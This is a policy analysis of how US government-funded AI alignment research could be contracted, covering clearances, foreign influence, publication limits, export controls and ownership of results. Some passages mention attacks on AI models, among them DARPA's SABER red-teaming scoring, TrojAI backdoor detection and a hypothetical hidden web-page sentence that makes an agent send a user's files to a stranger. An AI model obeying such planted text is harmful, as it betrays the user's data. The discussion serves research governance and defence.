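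An organisation can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and tell DCSA what classified information it needs and why. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes that DCSA may refuse the request or ask for more information. The rule stops companies from collecting clearances just to impress customers, but it also means that a newcomer needs a customer or partner willing to sponsor it. The *FCL Sponsorship Pamphlet*, which DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, had issued by 2013, reports that officials sent back about a third of requests because of errors in the paperwork.

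After DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the organisation has 20 days to submit its forms and 45 days to submit investigation requests and fingerprints for its key managers. The key managers normally include the top executive, the chair of the board, the security officer and the official who handles insider threats, though one person can hold more than one post. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, another guide from the same jobs site, says that DCSA doesn't publish an expected completion time. Because the key managers need their own clearances, the 197-day average for a Secret clearance gives a rough idea of the wait.

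SABER's timetable was much shorter. A prime contractor had to be able to store Secret material before the award, and enough of its team's sites needed facility clearances within 90 days of it. An uncleared safety nonprofit therefore had almost no chance of leading a team, but it could have joined one led by a cleared contractor, which might then have sponsored it for a clearance.

AUECO lists some ways for a university to avoid building its own secure facility. Staff can work at the sponsor's site, although the university still needs a facility clearance, but not approval to store classified material. The university can set up a legally separate organisation to hold the clearance. The sponsor can also give a researcher a joint appointment and clear that person as one of its own staff. For a small nonprofit, the easiest option is probably a part-time post for one researcher at a place like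 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

### Foreign investors, donors and board members

Before granting a facility clearance, DCSA looks for foreign ownership, control or influence, usually shortened to FOCI. The organisation has to disclose, among other things:

- any foreign person or body that owns 5% or more of its shares
- any director, trustee or senior manager who isn't a US citizen
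- any foreign source that provides 5% or more of its income
- foreign income from all sources, if it comes to 30% or more of the total

None of these leads to automatic refusal. DCSA asks for a remedy based on which country is involved, how sensitive the classified information is and how much power the foreign party has. For a small investor with no right to appoint a director, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified information may be enough. If the investor can appoint a director, DCSA usually wants a formal agreement that puts cleared Americans on the board to oversee security. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to DCSA-approved US citizens.

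Most frontier labs would have foreign investment or income to disclose. SoftBank, a Japanese company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Labs also sell to customers abroad, so their foreign income could pass 30% even if no single customer accounted for much of it. A lab can afford lawyers to handle the disclosures, and it can put its classified work in a separate subsidiary.

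A nonprofit has no shareholders, but its donors and board matter in much the same way. For a nonprofit that spends $7 million a year, a foreign grant of $350,000 would reach the 5% threshold. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is one of the largest donors to AI safety, so this could easily happen. A gift from a citizen of a NATO country is unlikely to disqualify the nonprofit. A British trustee can normally keep his seat if the board formally excludes him from classified matters, but a British chief executive would be a much bigger problem because the top executive needs a clearance.

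DARPA wanted anyone submitting a classified SABER proposal to have resolved FOCI issues beforehand, and proposals were due 55 days after the call. A lab that began negotiating with DCSA on the day of the call would probably have been too late.

### How many researchers could take part?

There seems to be no public count of how many AI safety researchers in the United States are citizens. The nearest well-known figures come from the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which found that in 2022 about 37% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States and 38% in China.

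Where researchers studied is a poor measure of their citizenship. Many people who studied abroad have since become citizens, so the non-citizen share must be well below 63%. The sample also covers authors at a large machine learning conference, who may differ from safety researchers. The safety field has close ties to Britain and the rest of Europe, so it could have fewer Chinese researchers and still have many non-citizens.

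Even a moderate share of non-citizens makes it hard to clear a whole team. Suppose 30% of safety researchers are non-citizens, and an existing team of four is a random draw from the field. The chance that all four are citizens is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the non-citizen share is 15%, the chance is 52%. Some citizens will also fail the investigation or refuse to go through it.

A frontier lab with hundreds of safety staff could find four other people. A 25-person nonprofit might have only one expert on the method the government wants, and that person might not be a US citizen. AI Forge has a looser rule and accepts permanent residents as lead researchers. DARPA let permanent residents do some of the work on SABER, but not the parts involving classified or controlled unclassified information.

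### Splitting the work between open and cleared teams

The usual remedy is to have a large open team develop a method and a small cleared team test or use it. SABER comes close to this. Outside teams build the attack tools, and a government team, which may include staff from FFRDCs, UARCs and national laboratories, runs the tests. A university can work on the tools as a subcontractor if the prime contractor keeps non-citizens away from anything classified.

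TrojAI's hidden tests separated the two groups more completely, although the tests were not classified. In the first stage, IARPA planned to give each detector 24 hours to check 100 models with no person involved. A cleared team could run the same kind of test on secret models without telling the detectors' developers anything about those models.

But the arrangement limits which methods can compete. IARPA excluded any detector that explained a model's behaviour but relied on a person to decide whether the model had a backdoor. XAI's work on backdoors later showed that this approach was promising. Much interpretability research still depends on expert judgement, and a cleared tester may lack the expertise.

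The other cost is that the open team may not learn how its method failed. SABER's score for the attackers is

1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights. Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.5. The score is 1.67. If a better tool cuts P to 0.5, the score rises to 2.0. It also rises to 2.0 if the tool does no more damage but cuts T to 0.2. A university researcher who saw only the score could not tell which had happened, while a cleared colleague at the test would know at once.

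This would matter even more in alignment research, where the details of a failure are often the most useful result. If the training changes that disrupted TrojAI's detectors had been secret, the teams would have seen their scores fall without knowing what to fix.

A cleared team can reduce the problem by building an unclassified example that fails in the same way. For instance, if a deception detector raises false alarms on intelligence reports, the team could write fictional reports that set off the same alarms. This takes skilled people, and it works only if they understand the failure well enough to reproduce it. The programme could also clear one or two members of the open team, who could watch the tests and help decide what their colleagues may safely know. It would need to choose them early, because a clearance takes more than six months on average.

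## Could the results be published?

Researchers could usually publish alignment work that the government funds as fundamental research. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave such research open unless an agency classifies it. But companies and nonprofits can't count on fundamental research status as readily as universities can, and a performer that lets a funder or a lab veto its papers can lose some of the protection that status gives.

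### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. The Department of Defense and the NSF sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer.

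President Reagan set the policy three years later in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with other scientists. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

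The directive's main rule is that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that thinks national security requires control has to classify the work. It can't leave a project unclassified and tell the researchers to keep the results secret. The agency should decide whether to classify the work before making the award, and review its awards periodically afterwards.

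The presidential directive makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes, which leaves room for export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned academics that the directive and its cover memo contained a loophole. A later president could also replace the directive without asking Congress.

None had done so by May 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the framework had largely persisted. It cites a 2024 report in which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the directive's principles were still valid.

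Since then, the government has mainly tightened the rules on who takes part. In January 2026 the Department of Defense barred companies on its list of Chinese military companies from receiving grants for fundamental research, and promised more vetting of foreign ties. Its announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, mentions no new limits on publication. The department also told certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations and report by 31 August 2026 if they wanted to stay eligible for federal research money. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published that August, also calls for more vetting but promises to roll back over-classification.

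### How an agency decides

The Department of Defense has had to remind its officials of the policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, a 2008 memo responded to concerns that limits on publishing unclassified research had increased since the September 2001 attacks. A second memo, the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), repeated the rule in more detail. That memo binds DARPA but not IARPA, which is outside the department, although NSDD-189 applies to both.

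The 2010 memo classifies research partly by the budget category that funds it. Basic research (category 6.1) normally counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Applied research (category 6.2) normally counts as fundamental only if a university does it on campus. DARPA funds both, so whether a company's project counts can depend on which budget category the programme manager uses.

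The memo doesn't mention independent nonprofits. A safety nonprofit doing basic research would probably be treated like a company, but its applied research wouldn't qualify automatically because it has no campus. This is rather odd for a nonprofit that publishes nearly everything, since that makes it more like a university than a company. The memo's definition only lists what fundamental research "includes", so an agency could extend the status to the nonprofit's applied work, but the nonprofit would have to ask.

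The programme manager identifies fundamental work before publishing the call for proposals, which should tell bidders what to expect. DARPA's calls usually ask bidders whether they consider their work fundamental, but the agency makes the final decision. The contracting officer, who signs for the government, can record that decision in writing. The manager and the performer must watch for later changes in the work, because a project that starts with public models may end with a request to try the method on a Navy system.

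Applied research on campus can lose its status if it is highly likely to disclose how a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defence. The two sides must also have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. The head of the agency must personally agree that the law requires any controls on campus research, so a cautious DARPA programme manager who wanted controls would have to persuade the director.

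### The clause that requires permission

The policy reaches a contractor through a clause in the Department of Defense's procurement rules, DFARS 252.204-7000. The clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. This covers a forum post or an email to a friend at another lab as well as a journal article. There are three exceptions:

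- The contracting officer has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

After its memos, the Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to deal with fundamental research. Any type of organisation can use the third exception, including a nonprofit or a company. But the parties must have discussed the project's scope and agreed that it is fundamental research, and the project must involve no "covered defense information", which is broadly the controlled unclassified information (CUI) that a defence contractor handles. A whole project could therefore lose the exception because of one CUI file, so a performer that doesn't need the file should turn it down or handle it under a separate agreement. The National Academies, which advise the government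 on science, argue that CUI has blurred the line drawn in NSDD-189.

A contractor without the exception must ask permission at least 10 business days before each release, according to the text of the clause on FindLaw, a legal website. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply.

It also requires the prime to put a similar restriction in every subcontract, and a subawardee has to send its requests through the prime. If a defence contractor leads a team and a university does the interpretability work, the university can't assume that working on campus will exempt it, because the prime may pass on its own terms. Under the 2010 memo, officials are supposed to prevent this. If the prime and the university agree that the university's part is fundamental research, and the agency certifies it, the restrictions on the prime should not pass down. A university should therefore get that determination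 before it signs the subcontract. The same applies to universities in AI Forge because they receive their money through subcontracts, even though their projects count as fundamental research.

The clause belongs to the procurement rules, so grants do not normally carry it, but other agreements can include it. *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement*, a list of terms from the defence company Textron Systems, repeats the ban almost word for word, with an "Agreement Officer" in place of the contracting officer. A nonprofit that chooses an other transaction agreement to avoid procurement rules should still read the terms on publication.

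The clause stayed in the procurement rules when they were rewritten in 2026. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026), issued that July, tells officers to include it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release. It keeps the exception for fundamental research. It also suspends the move to outside cybersecurity assessments planned for November 2026.

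### Export controls and foreign colleagues

Two sets of regulations control technology exports. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology, including technology with possible military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items.

If a researcher in Boston shows controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague in the same office, US regulations treat this as an export to China, and the researcher may need a licence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers foreign students on visas but not US permanent residents.

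Both the EAR and the ITAR exclude fundamental research. The EAR's exclusion covers technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It applies whoever employs the researchers, as long as they have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. The ITAR's exclusion applies only to accredited US universities and colleges. A university loses it by accepting restrictions on publication, or by taking government funding that comes with specific controls on who may see the results.

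| | University, on campus | Company | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research money | Normally fundamental | Normally fundamental | Probably fundamental |
| Applied research money | Normally fundamental | Needs a specific decision | Needs a specific decision |
| EAR exclusion | Yes, if free to publish | Yes, if free to publish | Yes, if free to publish |
| ITAR exclusion | Yes, if free to publish | No | No |

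Universities have sometimes treated NSDD-189 itself as their protection. A handout from their association, COGR (2001), describes the directive as excluding university research from export controls. This is an overstatement, because the directive leaves statutes in force, and a university also has to meet the conditions in the regulations.

A publication veto therefore matters even if the funder never uses it. If a university signs a contract containing the disclosure clause, without a written determination that the work is fundamental, the government can refuse permission for any paper. By accepting that power, the university has accepted a restriction on publication, so neither exclusion covers the results. It must then check whether the results are on a control list. If they are, it may need a licence before it can show them to a foreign student, even one who was going to do the experiments.

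Losing the exclusion could have little practical effect, because the university could probably share many general AI methods with most foreign colleagues without a licence. But it still has to check, and a licence could become necessary if the project moves towards a military use. Under the EAR, the exclusion applies again once the restriction ends.

A funder can read papers before publication without causing this problem, which arises when someone other than the researchers can block publication. The EAR allows a temporary delay to protect patents, and a review to check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A right to comment is also harmless if the researchers are free to ignore the comments.

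The August 2026 strategy promises to update and streamline export controls, and the White House cites looser rules for drone exports as an example. The strategy's plans for export controls include no change to the exclusions for fundamental research.

### Three alignment projects

#### A method for reading a model's internal states

Suppose a university team uses a DARPA grant to develop a probe that detects when an open-weight model is about to deceive its user. This is among the clearest cases for publication in alignment research. The method is general, the model is public and the work takes place on campus, so the team should be free to publish the paper and the code.

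A nonprofit doing identical work under a contract funded with applied research money would need written permission to release the results, unless it had obtained a determination first, even though the science would be no more sensitive. Publishing would become harder for either team if DARPA asked it to try the probe on a military planning agent, because the results might reveal the agent's weaknesses. The team could keep the method publishable by putting that test in a separate agreement or leaving it to a cleared partner.

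#### A serious weakness in a deployed model

Suppose the team instead finds that a sentence hidden on a web page makes a popular AI agent send its user's files to a stranger. If the project is fundamental research, the department can ask the researchers to delay publication, but it would have to classify the finding to compel them. Classification would also be a poor remedy, because anyone with a subscription to the agent might rediscover the flaw.

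The exception for the performance of military systems would not help the department much either. It depends on restrictions already recorded in the agreement, so officials couldn't first invoke it after seeing an alarming draft. They would have a stronger case for secrecy if the military used the same agent and the paper described how it failed in military use.

The problem is more urgent for a nonprofit working under the disclosure clause without a determination. Read literally, the clause requires the nonprofit to get written permission before telling anyone outside the organisation about a flaw, even the agent's developer, which is the one company that could fix it. A sensible contracting officer would surely agree, but approval might take more than a day. Before signing a contract, a nonprofit that tests commercial models should negotiate standing permission to report flaws to their developers.

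#### Work that uses a lab's confidential weights

In the third project, a frontier lab lets a university study its best model through an interface that keeps the weights on the lab's servers. The lab will want to read the paper before it is published. The university can probably keep the EAR exclusion if the lab may remove only its own confidential information, within a fixed period. If the lab may also block conclusions it dislikes, the university loses the exclusion because it has accepted a proprietary restriction. The ITAR's wording is stricter, so universities should be more careful with any project that has military content.

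Confidential details can't always be separated cleanly from findings. A paper reporting that a probe works best at layer 30 of 90 reveals how many layers the model has. The team could write "a third of the way through the model" instead and lose little. A paper that explains a failure by a peculiarity of the lab's training data would be much harder to edit without losing the point.

The exclusions protect the results of research but not controlled technology supplied for it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Under a similar rule, a lab might need a licence to send weights to a British partner even if both planned to publish all their findings.

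### Government, lab and self-imposed secrecy

Researchers may be unable to publish their work for several reasons. The government may have classified it, or a contract may require the government's permission to publish. A lab may be enforcing a confidentiality agreement or reviewing its own employees' work. Or a safety group may have decided on its own that the result is too dangerous to share.

A frontier lab that performs government research may itself want secrecy. It might ask to keep a monitoring method private so that rivals can't copy it, or so that future models can't learn about it from their training data. The first reason makes the work look like proprietary research, which NSDD-189 excludes from its definition of fundamental research. The second is a safety reason, but the agency would still be paying for results that other researchers couldn't use.

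Safety groups have a tradition of withholding their own research. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Unlike a group bound by a contract, such a group can later decide to publish. A voluntary delay while a developer repairs its model also doesn't count as accepting a restriction on publication. But the EAR excludes only results that the researchers intend to publish, so a group that decides to keep a method secret permanently may bring it under export controls.

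However, federal agencies must also require researchers to make federally funded publications and their supporting data free to read without an embargo, according to the Congressional Research Service. A group that wants to publish a paper about attacks but keep the list of working attacks private should raise this with its funder at the start.

### Should anyone review papers before publication?

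Review is easiest to justify for weaknesses in systems that people already use. Nobody can take back a published attack, and a short delay may give developers enough time to fix the flaw. A government reviewer may also know that an apparently harmless result applies to a military system the researchers have never heard of.

JASON's report describes changes since 1985 that strengthen the case for some control. Civilian technology now matters more to military strength, academic research has closer ties to commercial products, and China has become a serious technological competitor. All three changes apply to AI. A method for controlling AI agents could go from a university paper to a commercial product, and then to military use, within months.

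The main objection to restricting publication is that other researchers need to see the work to find its mistakes. Alignment research particularly needs this scrutiny, given how many TrojAI detectors turned out to be sensitive to small changes in training. Secrecy can also damage the security it is meant to protect by slowing research that the country needs. And a funder with a veto over publication could suppress an embarrassing result, such as evidence that a monitoring tool it had paid for didn't work.

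The 1982 finding that universities leaked little to the Soviet Union is weak evidence about AI today. JASON's conclusion is more useful, because its members considered the changes since 1985 and still supported the directive's principles. But those principles concern federally funded science in general, and a working attack on a deployed agent is an unusually dangerous result.

A general right to veto papers would therefore be hard to justify for most alignment research. It would be better to give the funder and the affected developer perhaps 30 days to comment on papers that describe serious weaknesses in deployed systems. The researchers would still decide whether to publish, which should preserve the export exclusions. DARPA would need to include this arrangement in its call for proposals, since the 2010 memo requires any publication review in an award to match the terms in the call.

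## Who would own the results?

The performer would normally own the results of a government alignment project, and the government would get a licence to use them. Some licences would only let officials run a program on one computer, while others would let them give its source code to the performer's competitors.

US law treats inventions separately from data and software. If a team finds a new way to detect deception in a language model, the method may be a patentable invention. The program that applies the method is software, and the test results are data. The government could therefore have a different licence for each part.

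### Inventions and the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other nonprofits and small companies keep ownership of the inventions they make under federal contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Presidential orders have since extended much the same terms to large companies.

The performer has to report an invention to the agency, generally within two months of the inventor telling the organisation's patent staff. The performer then has up to two years to decide whether to keep title. If it fails to report the invention or doesn't want title, the agency can take it. Nonprofits must also share royalties with the inventors and spend the rest on research or education, and they usually need the agency's permission to transfer title to another organisation.

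In return, the government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. The performer can still use the invention in its own products and license it to others.

The Act applies to any invention that the performer conceived or first made to work during the funded project. Suppose a lab's researchers think of a monitoring method in January, start a DARPA project in March and get the method working in June with project money. The government gets its licence even though the idea came before the project. If the lab had built a working version in February at its own expense, the method would have been background intellectual property and the Act would not have applied.

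The government also has march-in rights, which let it require the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to someone else on reasonable terms. An agency can use these rights if the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, isn't meeting a health or safety need, or has broken certain rules on public use or American manufacturing.

By August 2025, no agency had ever forced an owner to grant a licence in this way. That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard that his department was beginning the march-in process over the university's patents. The Biden administration had proposed in 2023 to let agencies consider an invention's price when deciding whether to march in, but it left office without finalising the proposal.

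In theory, an agency could march in on safety grounds if a lab patented a good method for controlling AI agents and refused to license it to another developer. This would probably achieve little, because the other developer would get permission to use the method but not the lab's code, training data or advice. Many alignment methods may not even qualify for a patent, because US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical ones.

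### Data and software under a defence contract

An alignment project mostly produces code and data, so the rules on these are likely to matter more than patent rules. The Department of Defense's standard contract clauses set out several levels of rights, and which one applies depends mainly on who paid for the development.

| Government's rights | What the government may do | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
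| Unlimited | Use, change and release the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do so | The government alone |
| Government purpose | Use it freely inside the government, and share it outside for government purposes only | The government and the performer |
| Limited (technical data) | Use it inside the government, with few exceptions for sharing and none for ordinary manufacturing | The performer alone |
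| Restricted (software) | Run it on one computer at a time and keep backups, with few exceptions for sharing | The performer alone |

A government purpose is any activity in which the US government is a party, including a competition for a contract. For example, DARPA could give an interpretability tool to its author's main rival so the rival could check a Navy system. The rival would have to promise not to use the tool commercially, but its engineers would still have seen the source code.

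Government purpose rights normally last five years, unless the parties negotiate a different period, and the government then gets unlimited rights. The five years start when the parties sign the contract or option that requires the work, not when the performer finishes it.

Funding counts as mixed however little either side contributes. If the government pays $990,000 towards a piece of software and the company pays $10,000, the result is the same as if each had paid half. A small contribution can therefore gain a company five years of protection from commercial competitors. Even overhead counts as private money for this purpose, although the government may reimburse some of it.

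The funding test does not apply to all material. The government gets unlimited rights in studies, analyses and test data that the contract specifically requires, even if the performer paid for part of the work. When the government buys commercial software, it usually gets the same licence as other customers, as long as the terms comply with federal law.

Subawardees keep their own rights. The standard clauses forbid a prime contractor from using its power to award subcontracts as leverage to obtain rights in a subawardee's data or software. This protects a safety nonprofit that joins a large defence contractor's team, though the nonprofit should still read its subcontract carefully. It should also check which version of the clauses applies, because the department rewrote its procurement rules in 2026.

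### Grants and other transaction agreements

Grants have simpler terms. Under the federal rules for grants and cooperative agreements, the recipient may hold the copyright in what it produces, while the agency keeps a free, permanent right to use the work for federal purposes and to authorise others to do so. This right resembles government purpose rights, but it doesn't turn into unlimited rights after five years, and the agency doesn't need to work out who paid for each module.

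Under an other transaction agreement, neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the standard defence clauses apply automatically, so the parties can negotiate almost everything. A lab could ask for ten years of protection instead of five, or for a term that excludes its existing model from the deal. DARPA supplies a template agreement for its Disruptioneering programmes, which include CLARA, and lets bidders send suggested edits with their proposals.

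Freedom to negotiate helps a company with good lawyers more than it helps a small nonprofit. It also helps the government, which can ask for more than the standard clauses give it, as in CLARA.

### What Explainable AI and CLARA asked for

In its 2016 call for the XAI programme, DARPA said it preferred, but did not require, at least government purpose rights in all noncommercial software and technical data the programme produced. It also strongly encouraged bidders to choose terms in line with open-source practice.

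A company could therefore join XAI, keep ownership of its software and sell it. It could also base its proposal on a proprietary program, but it had to explain how the government would still reach its goals and suggest alternatives where the proprietary arrangement might cause problems. DARPA considered such restrictions when judging a proposal's contribution to its mission, the second most important of three criteria, so a company that insisted on secrecy could still win but would need a better proposal.

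Companies bidding for a procurement contract had to list any noncommercial software or data in which they would give the government less than unlimited rights. If a bidder left out the list, DARPA would assume that it had unlimited rights, unless the bidder could show that the funding was mixed. A separate list covered commercial software that might form part of a deliverable. If a bidder left out that list, DARPA would assume that it could use the software without restriction.

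The performers had to deliver their software as source code, subject to any rights they had claimed. DARPA also encouraged them to make the software work without programs they weren't delivering. Doing so would be awkward for a frontier lab whose interpretability tool works only on its own secret model.

CLARA, the 2026 programme on combining machine learning with logical reasoning, goes further. DARPA says in its answers to bidders that software and algorithms developed during the programme "should be open sourced." Granted AI (2026) reports that performers must use a licence that allows commercial use, and that DARPA prefers Apache 2.0, which AI Forge also encourages. Another permissive licence might therefore be acceptable.

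Openness is part of CLARA's research design. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a briefing by its programme manager, Benjamin Grosof (2026), describes a plan for one group of performers to build AI tools and another to combine them in a shared library. At the programme's hackathons, the teams building tools may use each other's. A secret tool would be of little use to the programme because other teams need to understand it and connect it to their own.

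A company that joins CLARA keeps the copyright in its code and can build closed products on it, but from the day of release, so can every competitor. The company gives up the five years of commercial protection it could have had under XAI. In return, it gets up to $2 million and, if other developers adopt its tool as a standard, perhaps some influence. These terms could suit a start-up that sells support and consulting. A frontier lab would have less reason to accept so small a sum for a tool its rivals could also use.

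The open-source requirement applies to what performers develop during CLARA, and they wouldn't necessarily have to release every program they already own. But DARPA says the programme focuses on open intellectual property, so a bidder with a secret model would be a poor fit even if the rules let it take part.

### An example: a lab extends its own tool

Suppose a frontier lab signs a procurement contract with DARPA on 1 March 2027, on terms like XAI's. The lab brings a proprietary model and an interpretability tool that it built with $4 million of its own money and has never sold. It then extends the tool to detect signs of deception inside the model. DARPA pays $600,000 of the extension's $1 million cost, and the lab pays the rest. The lab finishes the extension on 1 September 2028 and delivers it with a report on the findings.

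In the careless version, the lab lists no prior rights in its proposal. Its engineers write the new code directly into the old tool and keep no record of which budget paid for which part. The lab then delivers the whole program as source code.

In the careful version, the lab lists the old tool in its proposal as privately funded software. It keeps the extension in a separate module, records the costs and puts the correct restrictive markings on everything it delivers. It runs the model on its own servers and never delivers the weights.

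| | Careless version | Careful version | Open release, as in CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The lab, if it never delivers the weights | The lab | The lab, if DARPA accepts a closed model |
| Old tool | The lab, and possibly anyone the government chooses | The lab, and the government with restricted rights | The lab, unless it agrees to release the tool |
| Extension | The lab, and possibly anyone the government chooses | The lab, and the government and its contractors for government purposes; from March 2032, anyone the government chooses | Anyone |
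| Findings in the report | The lab, and anyone the government chooses | The lab, and anyone the government chooses | Anyone, once published |

The biggest difference concerns the old tool. In the careless version, the lab might still prove that it had paid for the tool, but only by untangling the code and the accounts afterwards. If it failed, a $600,000 contribution from DARPA could give the government broad rights in a $4 million program.

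The five-year period leaves the lab only three and a half years to exploit the finished extension before the government's rights become unlimited on 1 March 2032. The lab can still sell the extension after that, but the government could publish the code online.

The lab could also divide the extension itself, so that its $400,000 pays for a part that connects the tool to the secret model and DARPA's $600,000 pays for a general deception detector. If the lab builds the connecting part outside the contract and entirely at its own expense, the government gets only restricted rights in it. But the government gets unlimited rights in the detector immediately, because the lab no longer helps pay for it. Dividing the extension this way makes sense if the connecting part reveals secrets and the detector doesn't. If the lab mainly wants to keep the detector from competitors, it would do better to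 share the cost and accept government purpose rights.

The lab's rights to its model are safest if it never delivers the model and doesn't use project money to change it. But if the researchers retrain a copy to behave deceptively for an experiment, DARPA has helped pay for the new weights. The standard definitions of software and technical data date from long before large language models, and it isn't obvious how they apply to weights. The lab should settle this before it signs, or retrain an open-weight model instead.

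The findings are hardest to keep private. The contract requires the report, so the government gets unlimited rights in it even though the lab paid 40% of the cost. Copyright also doesn't protect facts. If the report shows that deceptive answers leave a recognisable trace in the model's middle layers, any reader can look for the same trace in another model. The lab might patent the detection method, but the government would have its free licence under the Bayh-Dole Act. If the lab wants to keep any details secret, it should leave them out of the report, unless the contract requires them.

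### Should the results be open?

The government wants broad rights partly to avoid depending on one supplier. In the XAI call, DARPA warned that narrower rights could raise the cost of software over its lifetime, and said it wanted parts that later developers could replace or modify. If the Army had only restricted rights in a monitor for AI agents, it might have to pay the original lab to adapt the monitor whenever it changed agents. With government purpose rights, it could let other suppliers bid for that work.

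Broad rights also make a tool easier to distribute. In a call that covers research on software security, DARPA describes releasing tools as open source to researchers, defence companies and the Department of Defense. The same approach would help with alignment research if many organisations needed to monitor their models but few could build the tools themselves.

Even a lab with no objection to helping the government has good reasons to be cautious. Its interpretability tools may reveal how it designs or trains its models. A mistake in the paperwork could cost it far more than the award is worth. If the government has unlimited or government purpose rights in a tool, the lab can't rely on its own usage policy to stop the government from applying that tool to weapons or surveillance. It could at least try to negotiate such limits for software it sells commercially.

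People who care about AI safety have two conflicting worries about ownership. One is that a lab will keep a useful safety method to itself. If only one company can detect deception in its models, the public is still exposed to deceptive models from other companies. Government purpose rights would only partly solve this problem. CAISI could use the method to test a model for the government, but other developers couldn't use it in their own products until the government's rights became unlimited, and then only if the government released the code.

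The opposite worry is that openly released safety research will help developers build more capable models, as has happened before. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested ideas for H3, a more efficient type of language model, on a task inspired by Anthropic's interpretability research. In XAI, too, Berkeley's explanation methods made image classifiers more accurate.

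These examples show that the worry is reasonable, but they don't show that secrecy would be better. Human feedback made models both more useful and easier to direct. A frontier lab that kept an interpretability method private could still use it to improve its own models, so secrecy would hold back its competitors without necessarily slowing the lab. The public would then lose much of the safety benefit and still bear some of the risk.

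The case for open release depends on the tool. A test that catches a model hiding its intentions probably improves safety more if every developer has it, although developers could misuse it by training models to pass. A method for training a model with half the computing power is a much worse candidate for open release, even if researchers discovered it while studying alignment. The Apache 2.0 licence grants the same permissions for all of these uses.

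An agency could negotiate a narrower licence through an other transaction agreement. For example, a lab could keep its tool private but agree to let any AI developer use it free to test and monitor models. The licence could forbid using the tool to train more capable models. This would address both worries better than full secrecy or full openness, but the ban would be hard to enforce, because a developer could use what it learned about its model from the tool in the next training run.

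## Would frontier labs take defence research money?

Frontier labs have signed defence agreements worth far more than a research award, but mainly to adapt their products for military use. They have done much less defence-funded research. A lab that joined an alignment programme would probably do so for information, influence or goodwill, because the money would make little difference to its finances.

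### What labs have sold, and what they have given away

In July 2025 the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out tasks in several steps (CDAO, 2025). Each award has a ceiling of $200 million, but the labs may receive much less. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts. The department's notice for OpenAI's award called it an other transaction agreement for a prototype.

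Under an agreement like this, a lab adapts a model it already sells, whereas a DARPA performer investigates an unanswered question and hands over its findings. The awards are good evidence that four labs will work with the military and can sign a federal agreement, but weak evidence that they would accept a research programme's terms on publication and ownership.

Some of the labs had to change their rules first. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security work, but kept the two bans that later caused its dispute with the department.

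Examples of labs in DARPA research are harder to find. Google Research helped to make GARD's shared tools and data, but DARPA's acknowledgement of that help doesn't show whether the agency paid for it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition that ended in 2025, teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part as suppliers, giving the teams models and credits. The plan for AI Forge gives labs a similar role.

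### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Both sides accept most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The defence department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

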